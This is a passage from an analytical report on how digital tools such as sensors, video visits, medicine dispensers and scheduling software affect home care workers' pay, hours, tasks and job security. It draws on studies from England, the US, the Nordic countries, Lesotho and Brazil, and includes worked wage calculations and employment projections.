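Much of the sector still pays workers only for time spent with clients. In a survey of more than 300 home care workers in England by the public service union UNISON (2023), 75% received no pay for travel between visits. The union says that travel takes 19% of the working day, but the providers' association gave the same estimate in 2012, so this may not be a new measurement. Zero-hours contracts have become only slightly less common. Moore and Hayes cite a figure of 58% of home care workers on these contracts in 2016, compared with about half across the UK in 2022/23.

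In 2013 an employment appeal tribunal ruled that travel between visits can count as working time for the minimum wage. An employer can still pay only for contact time if average pay over all working time stays above the legal minimum. According to the Homecare Association (2026), the median wage of £12.60 was 39p above that minimum. An employer paying this wage would break the law if two minutes of each working hour were unpaid. Resolution Foundation's *A better social care system must start with better conditions* estimates that over 21,000 care workers earn less than the minimum wage, and says unpaid travel probably makes the true figure higher.

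The sum that matters to such a worker is:

Earnings per hour worked = hourly rate × paid hours ÷ all hours worked

A care worker paid £12.60 an hour for contact time only, who spends 19% of her working time on unpaid travel, earns £10.21 for each hour worked. If better routes cut her travel by a third, she earns £10.90. Her weekly pay is the same, but she gets home earlier. Scheduling software is therefore one of the few tools that helps workers on contact pay even if they receive no extra money, but it doesn't raise their pay per hour worked to the legal minimum.

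Lambert, Dale and colleagues (2026), in *The work-related quality of life of the adult social care workforce*, surveyed 3,008 staff in England in autumn 2025. Of these, 60% said they had enough time to do their job within paid hours, up 8 percentage points from 2023, and home care staff were more positive than average on most questions. Some of the rise is probably recovery from the pandemic, because the 2023 survey came soon after it. Digital records also spread during these years, but the survey can't separate their effect from other causes. Staff were less positive about pay, with 56% reporting that they had little or no financial security.

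### Less burden or less work

People who design care technology often promise to reduce the burden on caregivers, but caregivers paid by the hour may hear that as a threat. *We Are the Dirty Hands* (Green, Ruth and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between reducing a caregiver's burden, which makes the same job less tiring or stressful, and reducing her work, which cuts her hours and therefore her income.

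The study included two workshops in the United States in autumn 2024. One had 18 personal health aides, who help older people in their own homes, and the other had six certified nursing assistants, who work in care facilities and have more formal training. All the aides were Pacific Islanders, and 23 of the 24 participants were women. Each workshop had two sessions of about three hours.

Participants discussed an imaginary system of home sensors with a voice assistant for the older person and an app for the caregiver. In a short film, the system predicts that a man may fall, tells him to sit down and alerts his aide, who is doing the laundry. She comes to do a balance exercise with him. The groups then listed good and bad consequences and designed changes, such as an off switch for the camera.

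One aide said that the system could make the work less stressful but might "cut down our hours". Another interrupted the brainstorming to ask whether the system would take away her job. The nursing assistants asked why anyone would need a caregiver if everything was smart, but they thought their own jobs were fairly safe because their patients needed so much hands-on help.

Lighter hours are probably the most at risk. In a hypothetical example, an aide works an eight-hour shift and spends three hours sitting with a client who mostly sleeps. If sensors take over the watching and the agency cuts the shift to five hours, she loses 37.5% of her pay but still does all the lifting and washing. Her total burden falls, but her average paid hour is harder.

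The aides also feared that an agency installing the system might charge clients more, and that some aides might then offer the same clients cheaper care "under the table". One participant had already lost a job in a similar way, to a friend who offered to look after the same couple for less. Workers in such arrangements have no agency to turn to if a client is violent or doesn't pay. The shift would also distort the statistics, because the agency's records would show fewer hours of care even if clients were getting as much as before.

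Nobody in the workshops had used the system, so these are all predictions. The method asks people to imagine harms and doesn't measure how likely they are. Twenty-four people recruited through doctors and one retirement community also can't represent the whole workforce. However, the fear about hours follows directly from hourly pay, and it matches what happened to wages in south-west England when councils stopped paying for time they considered unproductive.

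Some participants wanted to use the system's data themselves. One aide designed a button for logging what she did, partly to support a request for a raise.

### Workers who kept their own records

In *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Healthcare Work*, Ming, Tolera and colleagues (2025) adapted the free smartphone app WeClock for home care workers in New York State. The app tracks a worker's location and lets her keep a journal of the day. Workers could also upload timesheets and payslips. The researchers worked with a non-profit linked to the healthcare union 1199SEIU. Six workers tried the app for a week, and 13 then used it for four to eight weeks.

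One way to check a care worker's pay is to compare where she was, what her employer logged and what her payslip shows for the same day. For one woman, these records differed by about 30 minutes over the study period. Another noticed, while uploading her payslip, that her employer hadn't paid her for overtime on a holiday. Both discrepancies are small, but employers' systems are unlikely to check for them.

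In 138 journal entries, the workers reported paying for a bus or taxi 36 times and arriving early or leaving late 19 times. They said they felt satisfied with their work in 113 of the entries. The counts of extra work are probably too low, because many workers saw staying late or helping a client's family as part of caring. One woman wrote down few examples because she felt she was just doing what she usually did.

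Like an employer's visit log, the app could show that a worker was in a building but not what she was doing there. It consistently recorded one worker's shifts as starting later and being shorter than they were, possibly because of a poor connection. Few people uploaded timesheets unless a researcher was guiding them, and the team had to ask workers to confirm their hours by phone or text. The study therefore gave workers a little more unpaid work, although they received gift cards for taking part.

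Knowing about a shortfall also didn't give anyone the power to recover it. "I can't defend myself," said one worker, who wanted support from colleagues or the non-profit. Others worried that an agency might dismiss people for recording extra tasks, since agencies tell staff not to do them. The campaigners said they would need data from hundreds of workers to represent the region. One organiser, who wanted collective action, feared that people who had filled in a journal would feel they had already done their part.

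### Where staff felt relief

The best evidence of lighter work comes from Finnish home care. Hoffrén-Mikkola, Teeri and colleagues (2025), in *Organization of remote home care and employee job satisfaction and workload*, surveyed 103 staff who made video visits for five home care organisations in 2022, and 43 replied. In three organisations, these staff worked in a central office and did almost only video visits. In the other two, they made the calls between ordinary home visits, and video usually made up less than a quarter of their work with clients.

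| What staff said video care had done to their own work | Central office (15 people) | Calls between home visits (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Greatly reduced the strain | 8 | 0 |
| Greatly reduced the feeling of hurry | 8 | 0 |
| Greatly improved the physical load | 11 | 1 |
| Made the pace faster | 1 | 7 |
| Worsened the mental load | 3 | 6 |

The central staff no longer lifted clients or drove between houses. One wrote that her physical health had improved considerably after nearly three years of video work. Staff who combined video calls with home visits mostly reported no change. Some were glad to drive less, but one said the calls came on top of the normal visits and hadn't reduced the amount of work. Video work therefore relieved staff mainly when it replaced their old job rather than being added to it.

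The comparison has several problems, some of which Hoffrén-Mikkola and colleagues acknowledge. The organisations with central offices were in larger towns and had offered video care since 2016 to 2019. The others had only begun in 2021 or 2022 and may still have been learning. Nobody measured workload before the change. The questionnaire took about 15 minutes, so the busiest people may have ignored it.

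The central staff may also have been people the job suited. Hoffrén-Mikkola, Eloranta and colleagues (2024) use the same survey in *Finnish telehomecare workers’ satisfaction with the inclusion of telehomecare* and conclude that video posts work well for home care workers with injuries or muscle and joint problems. Staff who had a say in whether to start video work were also more satisfied with it. A video post may let a worker whose back can no longer take the lifting stay in home care, a large gain that would barely change an average workload score.

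Care workers still have to do the lifting in person, so if a central office takes over the short, easy check-ups, the staff who travel are left with a higher share of heavy visits. The published figures cover only workers who make video calls, so they would not include any extra load on their colleagues.

### More care in a day

Interreg North Sea's *Technology That Cares*, a leaflet from an EU-funded project promoting care technology, reports a survey of 87 home care professionals in Sweden, Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium and France. They used tools such as digital locks, medicine dispensers and video visits. Of these, 57% (about 50 people) said that efficiency gains let them provide more care per day, and half said that technology helped them to plan their day. Both figures are based on the respondents' impressions.

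More care per day is good for clients. Whether the worker gains depends on where the time for an extra visit comes from. Someone on contact pay who makes ten half-hour visits a day earns £63 at the English median wage. If better scheduling fits an eleventh visit into an unpaid gap in her day, she earns another £6.30. If she cuts every visit to 27 minutes to make room for it, and her employer pays by the minute, she earns 63p less than before and has one more journey to make. A salaried worker earns the same either way, although she may find the day more worthwhile or more tiring.

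The leaflet also reports that 60% of respondents said they didn't give less personal care when using digital tools. It presents this as reassuring, but up to 40% gave some other answer. By contrast, CARE's *Experiences of Digital Technology for Home Support Workers* (2023) concludes from research in New Zealand that the technologies often add to an already heavy burden of unpaid labour. Digital tools also added unpaid work for the Rwandan midwives who finished their data entry at home.

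Extra jobs aren't necessarily a gain for workers. In the Japanese nursing homes with care robots, the additional posts were temporary or part-time, with fewer benefits.

### Rules that pass a gain on

UNISON's Ethical Care Charter is a voluntary commitment by councils and care providers to better conditions in home care, including a living wage and paid travel time. Fifteen councils had adopted it by 2016. Moore and Hayes studied seven councils that had adopted it and found that only one paid providers by the minute. Even there, one provider covered the difference between planned and logged time itself because it didn't want to lose staff. The councils could use the same monitoring technology without deducting unpaid minutes from workers' wages, but they had to pay higher fees.

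Legal rules have had mixed results. Wales introduced regulations in 2017 to limit zero-hours contracts in home care. Most of the 291 participants in the survey for the Welsh Government said the regulations had made no difference to their role, and those who knew little about the regulations were more likely to say so. Some care workers reported more stable employment, but others said the less flexible contracts had driven colleagues away. Workers asked for pay for the full day, including travel, and smaller areas to cover.

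New York passed a law in 2022 that promised home care workers a higher minimum wage, but Ming and colleagues write that workers did not benefit because the funds were misappropriated.

England is introducing collective bargaining for its 1.5 million social care workers. A new body of workers and employers will negotiate a Fair Pay Agreement (Resolution Foundation, 2025), and in July 2026 the government set out how the agreement will work (Thomas-Willis, 2026). The Homecare Association warns that the agreement will not improve conditions unless councils also pay providers enough to offer secure, paid shifts.

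None of these measures deals specifically with technology. Green and colleagues argue that employers should pay care workers for operating sensors and interpreting their alerts if these tasks become part of the job. Care workers have often received no extra pay for other new duties. In the English workforce survey, 59% of direct care staff sometimes or often carried out health tasks delegated by nurses and other professionals, such as monitoring blood sugar. Of these, 85% received no extra pay, and only 2% said their hourly rate had gone up. A union could negotiate a clause on digital tasks, and one of the New York organisers thought workers' own records would help in writing such contracts.

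Paying care workers for the whole shift would change more than a supplement for each digital task would. The employer would bear the cost of travel and so have a reason to shorten it, and workers who finished a visit early would lose no pay. With travel at 19% of working time, an hour with a client would cost £15.56 in wages instead of £12.60, before national insurance and pensions. If software cut travel by a third through better routes, the cost would fall to £14.57. That saving could cover about a third of the increase, and the council would have to find the other £1.97 an hour.

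## How care workers' tasks and roles change

A union that wants to bargain over digital tasks needs to know what those tasks are and which older tasks have gone, because replacing ten minutes of easy work with ten minutes of awkward work changes a worker's job even if the hourly rate stays the same.

### Sorting the tasks

The fullest list of responsibilities is in the second report of *A New Era of Care* (2026), a series on AI in home care by the National Council on Aging, an advocacy group for older Americans. It covers 20 for home care workers and 20 for the agencies that employ them, and gives a benefit and a risk of AI for each.

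The entries don't separate tasks that a tool takes over from tasks that it only makes easier. Comparing the workers' 20 responsibilities with what cameras, dispensers and apps have done in practice gives a rough sorting:

| What present tools do | Tasks | What stays with the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the routine step | Looking in on a sleeping client, reminding someone to take a dose, adding up visits for a report, asking standard check-in questions | Driving out when the bed is empty, refilling the machine, answering alerts |
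| Assist | Writing notes, screening and deciding whom to refer, planning meals and rounds, reading heart rate and blood pressure | Correcting the draft, explaining the result, cooking, judging what a reading means for this client |
| Leave alone | Washing, dressing and toileting, lifting and turning, calming someone who is frightened | Nearly all of it |

None of the 20 responsibilities belongs entirely in the top row. In managing medicines, for example, a dispenser can remind the client and log the dose, but a worker still has to find out why someone is reluctant to take a tablet and ask the pharmacist about it.

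In the entries for bathing, dressing, eating, toileting and grooming, the listed benefit is that AI can help workers focus on tasks that need human hands. It doesn't help with the physical care itself. For turning clients in bed, the listed benefit is an alert, and a person still does the turning. The National Council on Aging writes that robots are beginning to reduce the strain of lifting, but gives no figures.

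It is harder to say whether digital tools can take over the task of noticing that a client has changed. The same report lists automatic transcription as the benefit for this task, which helps a worker write down what she has already noticed. But it also describes a wearable device from CarePredict that tracks walking speed, eating, night-time movement and bathroom trips. A study of 490 residents in six assisted living communities found 40% fewer hospital admissions and 69% fewer falls where the device was in use. A sensor can count bathroom trips far better than a worker who visits for half an hour, but it detects only the changes its designers chose to measure. In Sweden, staff found unopened medicine pouches in the homes of people whose dispensers had recorded every dose as taken.

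### What the mapping measures

The 40 entries rest on judgement, informed by half-hour interviews with eight experts, a ten-question survey of partner organisations and published material, including vendors' own. The National Council on Aging says it found very few rigorous independent evaluations. Some of its figures are company claims, such as 99.5% accuracy for a camera that detects falls. The CarePredict study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but it measured residents' falls and admissions, not caregivers' time.

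For nearly every tool, the report also predicts that workers can give more time to the human side of care because AI handles the routine part. In the Swedish municipalities with cameras and dispensers, however, the saved time usually went to more clients.

The list also doesn't weight tasks by the time they take. Bathing, dressing, eating, toileting and grooming together count as one responsibility, and help with hygiene devices counts as another. AI appears beside all 20 responsibilities, but the list doesn't measure how much of the working day it affects. The same tools would change a registered nurse's day much more than an assistant's, because assistants spend most of their day with clients.

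### Looking after the dispenser

Tools that remove visits need people to look after them. *Health professionals' experiences with the implementation of a digital medication dispenser* (Kleiven, Ljunggren and Solbjør, 2020) draws on interviews with 26 health professionals, including nurses, assistant nurses, occupational therapists and project leaders, in five Norwegian municipalities.

Before the dispensers came, a worker drove to the client and handed over the medicine, usually along with other help. The system was not perfect, and workers in a hurry sometimes left the medicine in the car. With the dispenser, the client takes the dose alone and staff have a new set of duties:

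- deciding which clients can manage the machine
- teaching them to use it
- refilling it, changing the batteries and maintaining it
- phoning when someone has not taken a dose
- getting help when it breaks

All five municipalities had technical problems. A dispenser could lock itself while a worker was filling it, and she then had to get help from a colleague or ring technical support. Home care staff were used to working alone but now depended on other people to finish a job they were still responsible for. Some were afraid to touch the machine in case they ruined its settings.

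These duties take little time compared with the 70 or so visits a month that a dispenser can replace, but they change what the work involves. Kleiven and colleagues describe a shift from doing things for clients to planning their care and training them. Staff had often found it quicker to do a task for a client than to teach the client to do it. One auxiliary nurse said she used to think of care as helping people, but now thought people should do what they still could themselves.

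The work therefore required more skill, in teaching as well as in fixing machines. Care workers gained some discretion and lost some. The teams decided which clients were suitable for a dispenser and refused to treat it as the standard solution, which gave them real power over clients' care. But they couldn't choose when an alarm would interrupt their work. Workers' status barely changed, because existing staff took on the new duties. The exception was a small group of "super users", who taught their colleagues because formal training was hard to arrange for people who worked different shifts and were rarely in the office.

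Many of the staff disliked the idea at first. One auxiliary nurse felt that "we were being replaced", but came to think the dispenser useful. Managers picked the interviewees, and these municipalities were among the few in Norway to have adopted the dispenser, so such changes of mind may be less common elsewhere. The list of new duties is more reliable, because the dispenser creates those duties whatever staff think of it.

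### At the screen and on call

Alarms from cameras and dispensers have expanded an existing job more than they have created a new one, because a worker already on the road usually responds. She becomes slightly better at handling devices but has less control over her day.

Nurses who make video visits have a more distinct role. They can't take blood sugar readings themselves, so teaching is again part of the job. They also decide when a colleague has to drive out, which gives them some control over other people's routes that nurses on ordinary rounds don't have. Their clinical skills could improve or decline, since they have to judge a client's condition by sight and voice but get less practice at wound care. The Finnish surveys of video staff concentrated on workload and satisfaction, so they don't show which is more likely.

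Remote monitoring gives workers discretion only if they can act on what they see. Temporary operators in Seoul could only pass requests on, while welfare officers elsewhere in South Korea, using the same check-in software, could arrange help themselves.

### A community health worker with a script

In Lesotho, community health workers use software that shows them what to do next. *Empowering Community Health Workers With Scripted Medicine* (Staehelin, 2025) followed ten new workers in a diabetes programme through two weeks of training and about 12 weeks of work in their own villages.

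An app on a tablet took care workers step by step through registering a household, testing blood sugar and diagnosing diabetes. In uncomplicated cases, it guided them in starting first-line medicines and adjusting the dose. It prompted them to refer more difficult cases to a health facility. Researchers also wrote short scripts for greeting a family, explaining a diagnosis and ending a visit.

These workers started people on medicines, which is usually a job for a nurse or doctor, so they did a much wider range of work than the health talks and reminders that fill many community health workers' days. However, they relied on the tablet for part of the expertise, and lost access to it when the battery ran out. Workers in the more rural district had trouble charging their tablets.

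Staehelin asked the workers to rate themselves on a five-point scale after the training and again after the fieldwork:

| Average of ten workers, out of 5 | After training | After about 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Autonomy | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Impact | 3.8 | 4.0 |

These scores are flat, since with ten people, one worker changing her rating by one point moves the average by 0.1. They are also high, but none of the workers had ever done the job without the script, and there was no comparison group. The scores do show that new recruits didn't feel like machine operators.

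In the interviews and recordings, workers found the app too restrictive when it required tasks in a fixed order. Staehelin cites other research in which community health workers welcomed software that blocked unsafe actions. Staehelin concludes that designers should make the medical steps that matter for safety mandatory and let workers plan the rest of the day.

The workers also changed how the script was used. Instead of registering a family together, they took each member aside, because the questions covered HIV. They also called out "koko" on entering a yard, and researchers added this to the script after watching them do it. The script improved because the workers were free to depart from it, and a programme that punished deviations would prevent such improvements.

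The effects on workers' status were uneven. One worker who described herself as shy said she could now speak freely to everyone, and others were proud of having persuaded reluctant neighbours to take the test. Workers in the more rural district rated their likely impact at 3.3 after training, compared with 4.2 in the other district, and some feared that people would see diabetes as a disease of the rich. Staehelin also warns that digital health programmes tend to give workers responsibility without power, which could drive them away.

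Similar prompts are reaching home care. The National Council on Aging describes Sensi.AI, a system that listens for signs of agitation in people with dementia and sends advice to the worker's phone. Calming someone is one of the tasks that other tools don't help with. An inexperienced worker might welcome the advice, but it becomes more like an instruction if her employer can see whether she followed it.

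### The argument for upgrading

Those who expect technology to improve care jobs argue that new tools bring new skills, and that these skills bring recognition. *Community Health Workers and the use of digital health* (Santos, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) examines this in the Brazilian state of Bahia. When the profession began there, community health workers needed little more than the ability to read and write. They now carry tablets, photograph wounds for the clinic's team and send in data that a nurse can see within a day or two.

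One worker said patients had more confidence in her when she entered their answers on a tablet than when she wrote them on paper. Santos and colleagues see this as a gain in social legitimacy for workers who have had little recognition. The evidence is slight. They interviewed six managers, union officials and nurses, held one focus group with five health workers from a single clinic, and spent 30 hours observing. The article set out to describe advantages, and no patients took part.

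The same fieldwork also found problems. A union official complained that the job now centred on entering data. The tablet accepted records only when the worker was at the patient's home, so sessions in schools went uncounted. For confidentiality reasons, only nurses could use the clinic's WhatsApp account, so health workers could not answer patients through it. The tablet may well impress patients without changing the worker's position in the clinic.

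In a larger Swedish study, *Assessing the Use of Welfare Technology in Social Care for Older Adults*, Naseer and Dellve (2025) sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 5,000 assistant nurses with at least five years' experience, and 1,163 replied. Of those who replied, 69.6% said that welfare technology had helped them develop competence. This figure includes every answer except "not at all", so it also covers people who thought it had helped only to some extent.

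They then estimated how strongly each kind of technology was linked to answering yes, after accounting for age, education, experience, workplace and the other tools. An odds ratio of 1 means no link. If half of the untrained nurses answered yes, an odds ratio of 4.59 would mean that about 82% of otherwise similar trained nurses did.

| | Share who had it | Odds ratio for new competence (95% interval) |
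|---|---|---|
| Training in welfare technology | 52% | 4.59 (3.28–6.42) |
| Video calls, shopping or exercise tools used with the client | 9–15% for each | 2.44 (1.58–3.79) |
| Digital records and planning | 73% | 2.08 (1.45–2.99) |
| Digital support with medicines | 31% | 1.59 (1.08–2.35) |
| Digital communication with colleagues | 23% | 1.28 (0.83–1.97) |
| Digital locks, cameras or sensors | 53% locks, 33% cameras or sensors | 1.05 (0.73–1.49) |

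Training matters more for care workers' competence than any device. Cameras and sensors save the most travel, since they can remove a whole night visit, but they show no link with competence. Tools that a worker and client use together show the strongest link, but they are the rarest. An employer who buys technology mainly to save visits is therefore unlikely to see much improvement in workers' skills.

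The survey can't show that training caused the difference, because keen nurses may both seek out courses and see more benefit in the tools. Only a third of respondents worked in home care, and most of the others worked in care homes. The response rate was low, especially among younger staff, which is another reason for caution. Competence doesn't automatically bring a better grade or higher pay. Some English care workers, for example, took on nursing tasks without extra pay.

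### The argument for fragmentation

The opposing argument is that technology splits the job, so that staff at screens monitor and talk to clients while those who travel are left with washing, lifting and toileting. Kleiven and colleagues cite the Swedish researcher Susanne Frennert, who compares the effect of welfare technology to the standardisation and control of a fast-food chain.

A hypothetical shift illustrates how the split affects workers who travel. A worker makes four ten-minute check-ups and six 28-minute visits for physical care, which gives about the Norwegian average of 21 minutes per visit. Each visit also requires 8½ minutes of travel and five of record-keeping, so the check-ups take 94 minutes in total. If a central office does them by video, she has time for two more physical care visits. Her employer would record a gain in productivity, but in a shift of about the same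 length she now makes eight visits and does 224 minutes of physical care instead of 168, a third more.

Services that separate monitoring from physical care also lose some of what workers learn in passing. In the Norwegian municipalities, a worker who brought medicine usually did several other tasks in the same visit and saw the client while doing them. A nurse in Salvador told Santos and colleagues that it is the community health worker who can explain that a patient sleeps badly because she has eight grandchildren living with her. Services that separate the two have more data about the client, but their visiting staff have less reason, and perhaps less time, to report what they see.

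Services have divided the work in different ways with the same equipment, so the studies don't support a general claim that these tools fragment care workers' jobs. One Swedish night patrol checks the cameras itself, so the job isn't split, while two other municipalities give that task to someone else. Finnish services differ in the same way over who does video visits.

Combining video work and home visits in one job has a drawback, however, because the Finnish staff who felt most relief did almost nothing but video work. Managers who want the benefits of video work therefore have a reason to separate it, and a large town has enough remote clients to fill an office. Jobs are thus more likely to fragment as services grow, at least for staff who travel. Timing how much of their shifts these staff spend on physical care before and after a video office opens would be an easy way to check this.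 Rotating staff between the office and the road would spread the heavy work, but would not suit those who took up video work because they can no longer lift.

### Which jobs are most exposed

Digital tools are most likely to displace care workers where one routine task fills a whole visit or job. In home care, this means night rounds, visits made only to hand over medicine, and hours of sitting with someone in case something happens. The tools are much less likely to replace a visit in which the worker hands over medicine and also helps the person shower.

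Office staff may be more exposed to automation than the care workers they schedule. The agency half of the National Council on Aging mapping includes rotas, payroll, billing, regulatory paperwork and the screening of job applicants, tasks that software can often do itself. One American company that handles finances for health care providers has automated pulling data from patient records, generating billing codes and flagging refused claims, which used to take staff hours. The report does not give the number of jobs affected.

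In Salvador, tablets also shifted data entry to community health workers. They used to fill in paper forms that another department typed up, and now they enter the data themselves on the doorstep. This account comes from a municipal manager, and nobody interviewed the typists.

Studies of these tools have found only small or ambiguous cuts in frontline labour. The clearest is a 3% fall in the number of full-time care workers in Japanese nursing homes with more robots, though these homes employed more people overall. English care workers lost paid time under electronic monitoring, but this doesn't count as a cut in labour because no device had taken over the care.

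These studies are poor evidence on whether technology displaces care workers, though. Researchers mostly study services that bought technology because they couldn't recruit, which have the least reason to cut staff or hours. A private agency that offers workers fewer hours after installing sensors is unlikely to invite a research team.

### Jobs lost and jobs never created

If a service needs 110 workers next year but buys cameras so that it can manage with the 100 it has, it dismisses nobody, but ten jobs are never created. People who would have applied for those jobs lose an opportunity without knowing it, though if nobody would have applied, no one is worse off.

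Projections for the United States suggest that the second kind of loss is more likely. The opening report of the National Council on Aging's *A New Era of Care* (2026) puts the home care workforce at 3.2 million. Drawing on the US Department of Labor's occupational outlook, it projects that jobs for home health and personal care aides will grow by 17% by 2034, much faster than the average occupation. It also projects 6.1 million home care job openings between 2024 and 2034. If the 17% applies to all 3.2 million workers, it adds about 540,000 jobs, so roughly nine in ten openings would come from people leaving.

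The next table shows what would happen if tools reduced the work needed per client and employers took the whole saving in staff:

| Cut in working time per client by 2034 | Jobs compared with today | Jobs never created | Existing jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +540,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | +360,000 | 190,000 | 0 |
| 10% | +170,000 | 370,000 | 0 |
| 15% | −20,000 | 540,000 | 20,000 |
| 20% | −200,000 | 540,000 | 200,000 |

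Employment would fall below today's level only if tools saved nearly 15% of the time each client needs. On the Norwegian schedules, halving the record-keeping, driving the best routes and replacing one visit with a remote check would together save about 65 minutes, or 16% of the shift. Employment would therefore fall only if all of these tools worked well for the same worker and none of the saved time went to more care. American aides often spend longer with each client, so they have less travel and paperwork to cut.

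Even a 20% cut would require few dismissals. It would remove about 20,000 existing jobs a year, while the sector is projected to have around 610,000 openings a year, mostly to replace workers who leave. The projection may already account for some new technology, in which case part of the saving in the table is counted twice.

The National Council on Aging cites early research that rates home care workers' risk of automation as very low because the work is physical, personal and different in every home, but it adds that more research is needed. Tiffany Hsieh of the non-profit Jobs for the Future, one of the experts in the report, said that physical care tasks "remain irreplaceable for now". Low pay also offers some protection, because an expensive robot is harder to justify when the median aide earns $34,900 a year. But low pay is also why so many aides leave for jobs in shops and fast-food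 restaurants, and an employer who can fill the gaps with cameras has less reason to raise wages to keep them.

About 9% of home care posts in England are vacant, so tools could reduce the number of posts needed by that much without displacing anyone in work, provided that the labour savings occur where the vacancies are. They would on remote rural rounds, which are hard to staff and offer the largest savings in travel. But in a town where recruitment is easy, a central video office could replace visits that local people make now.
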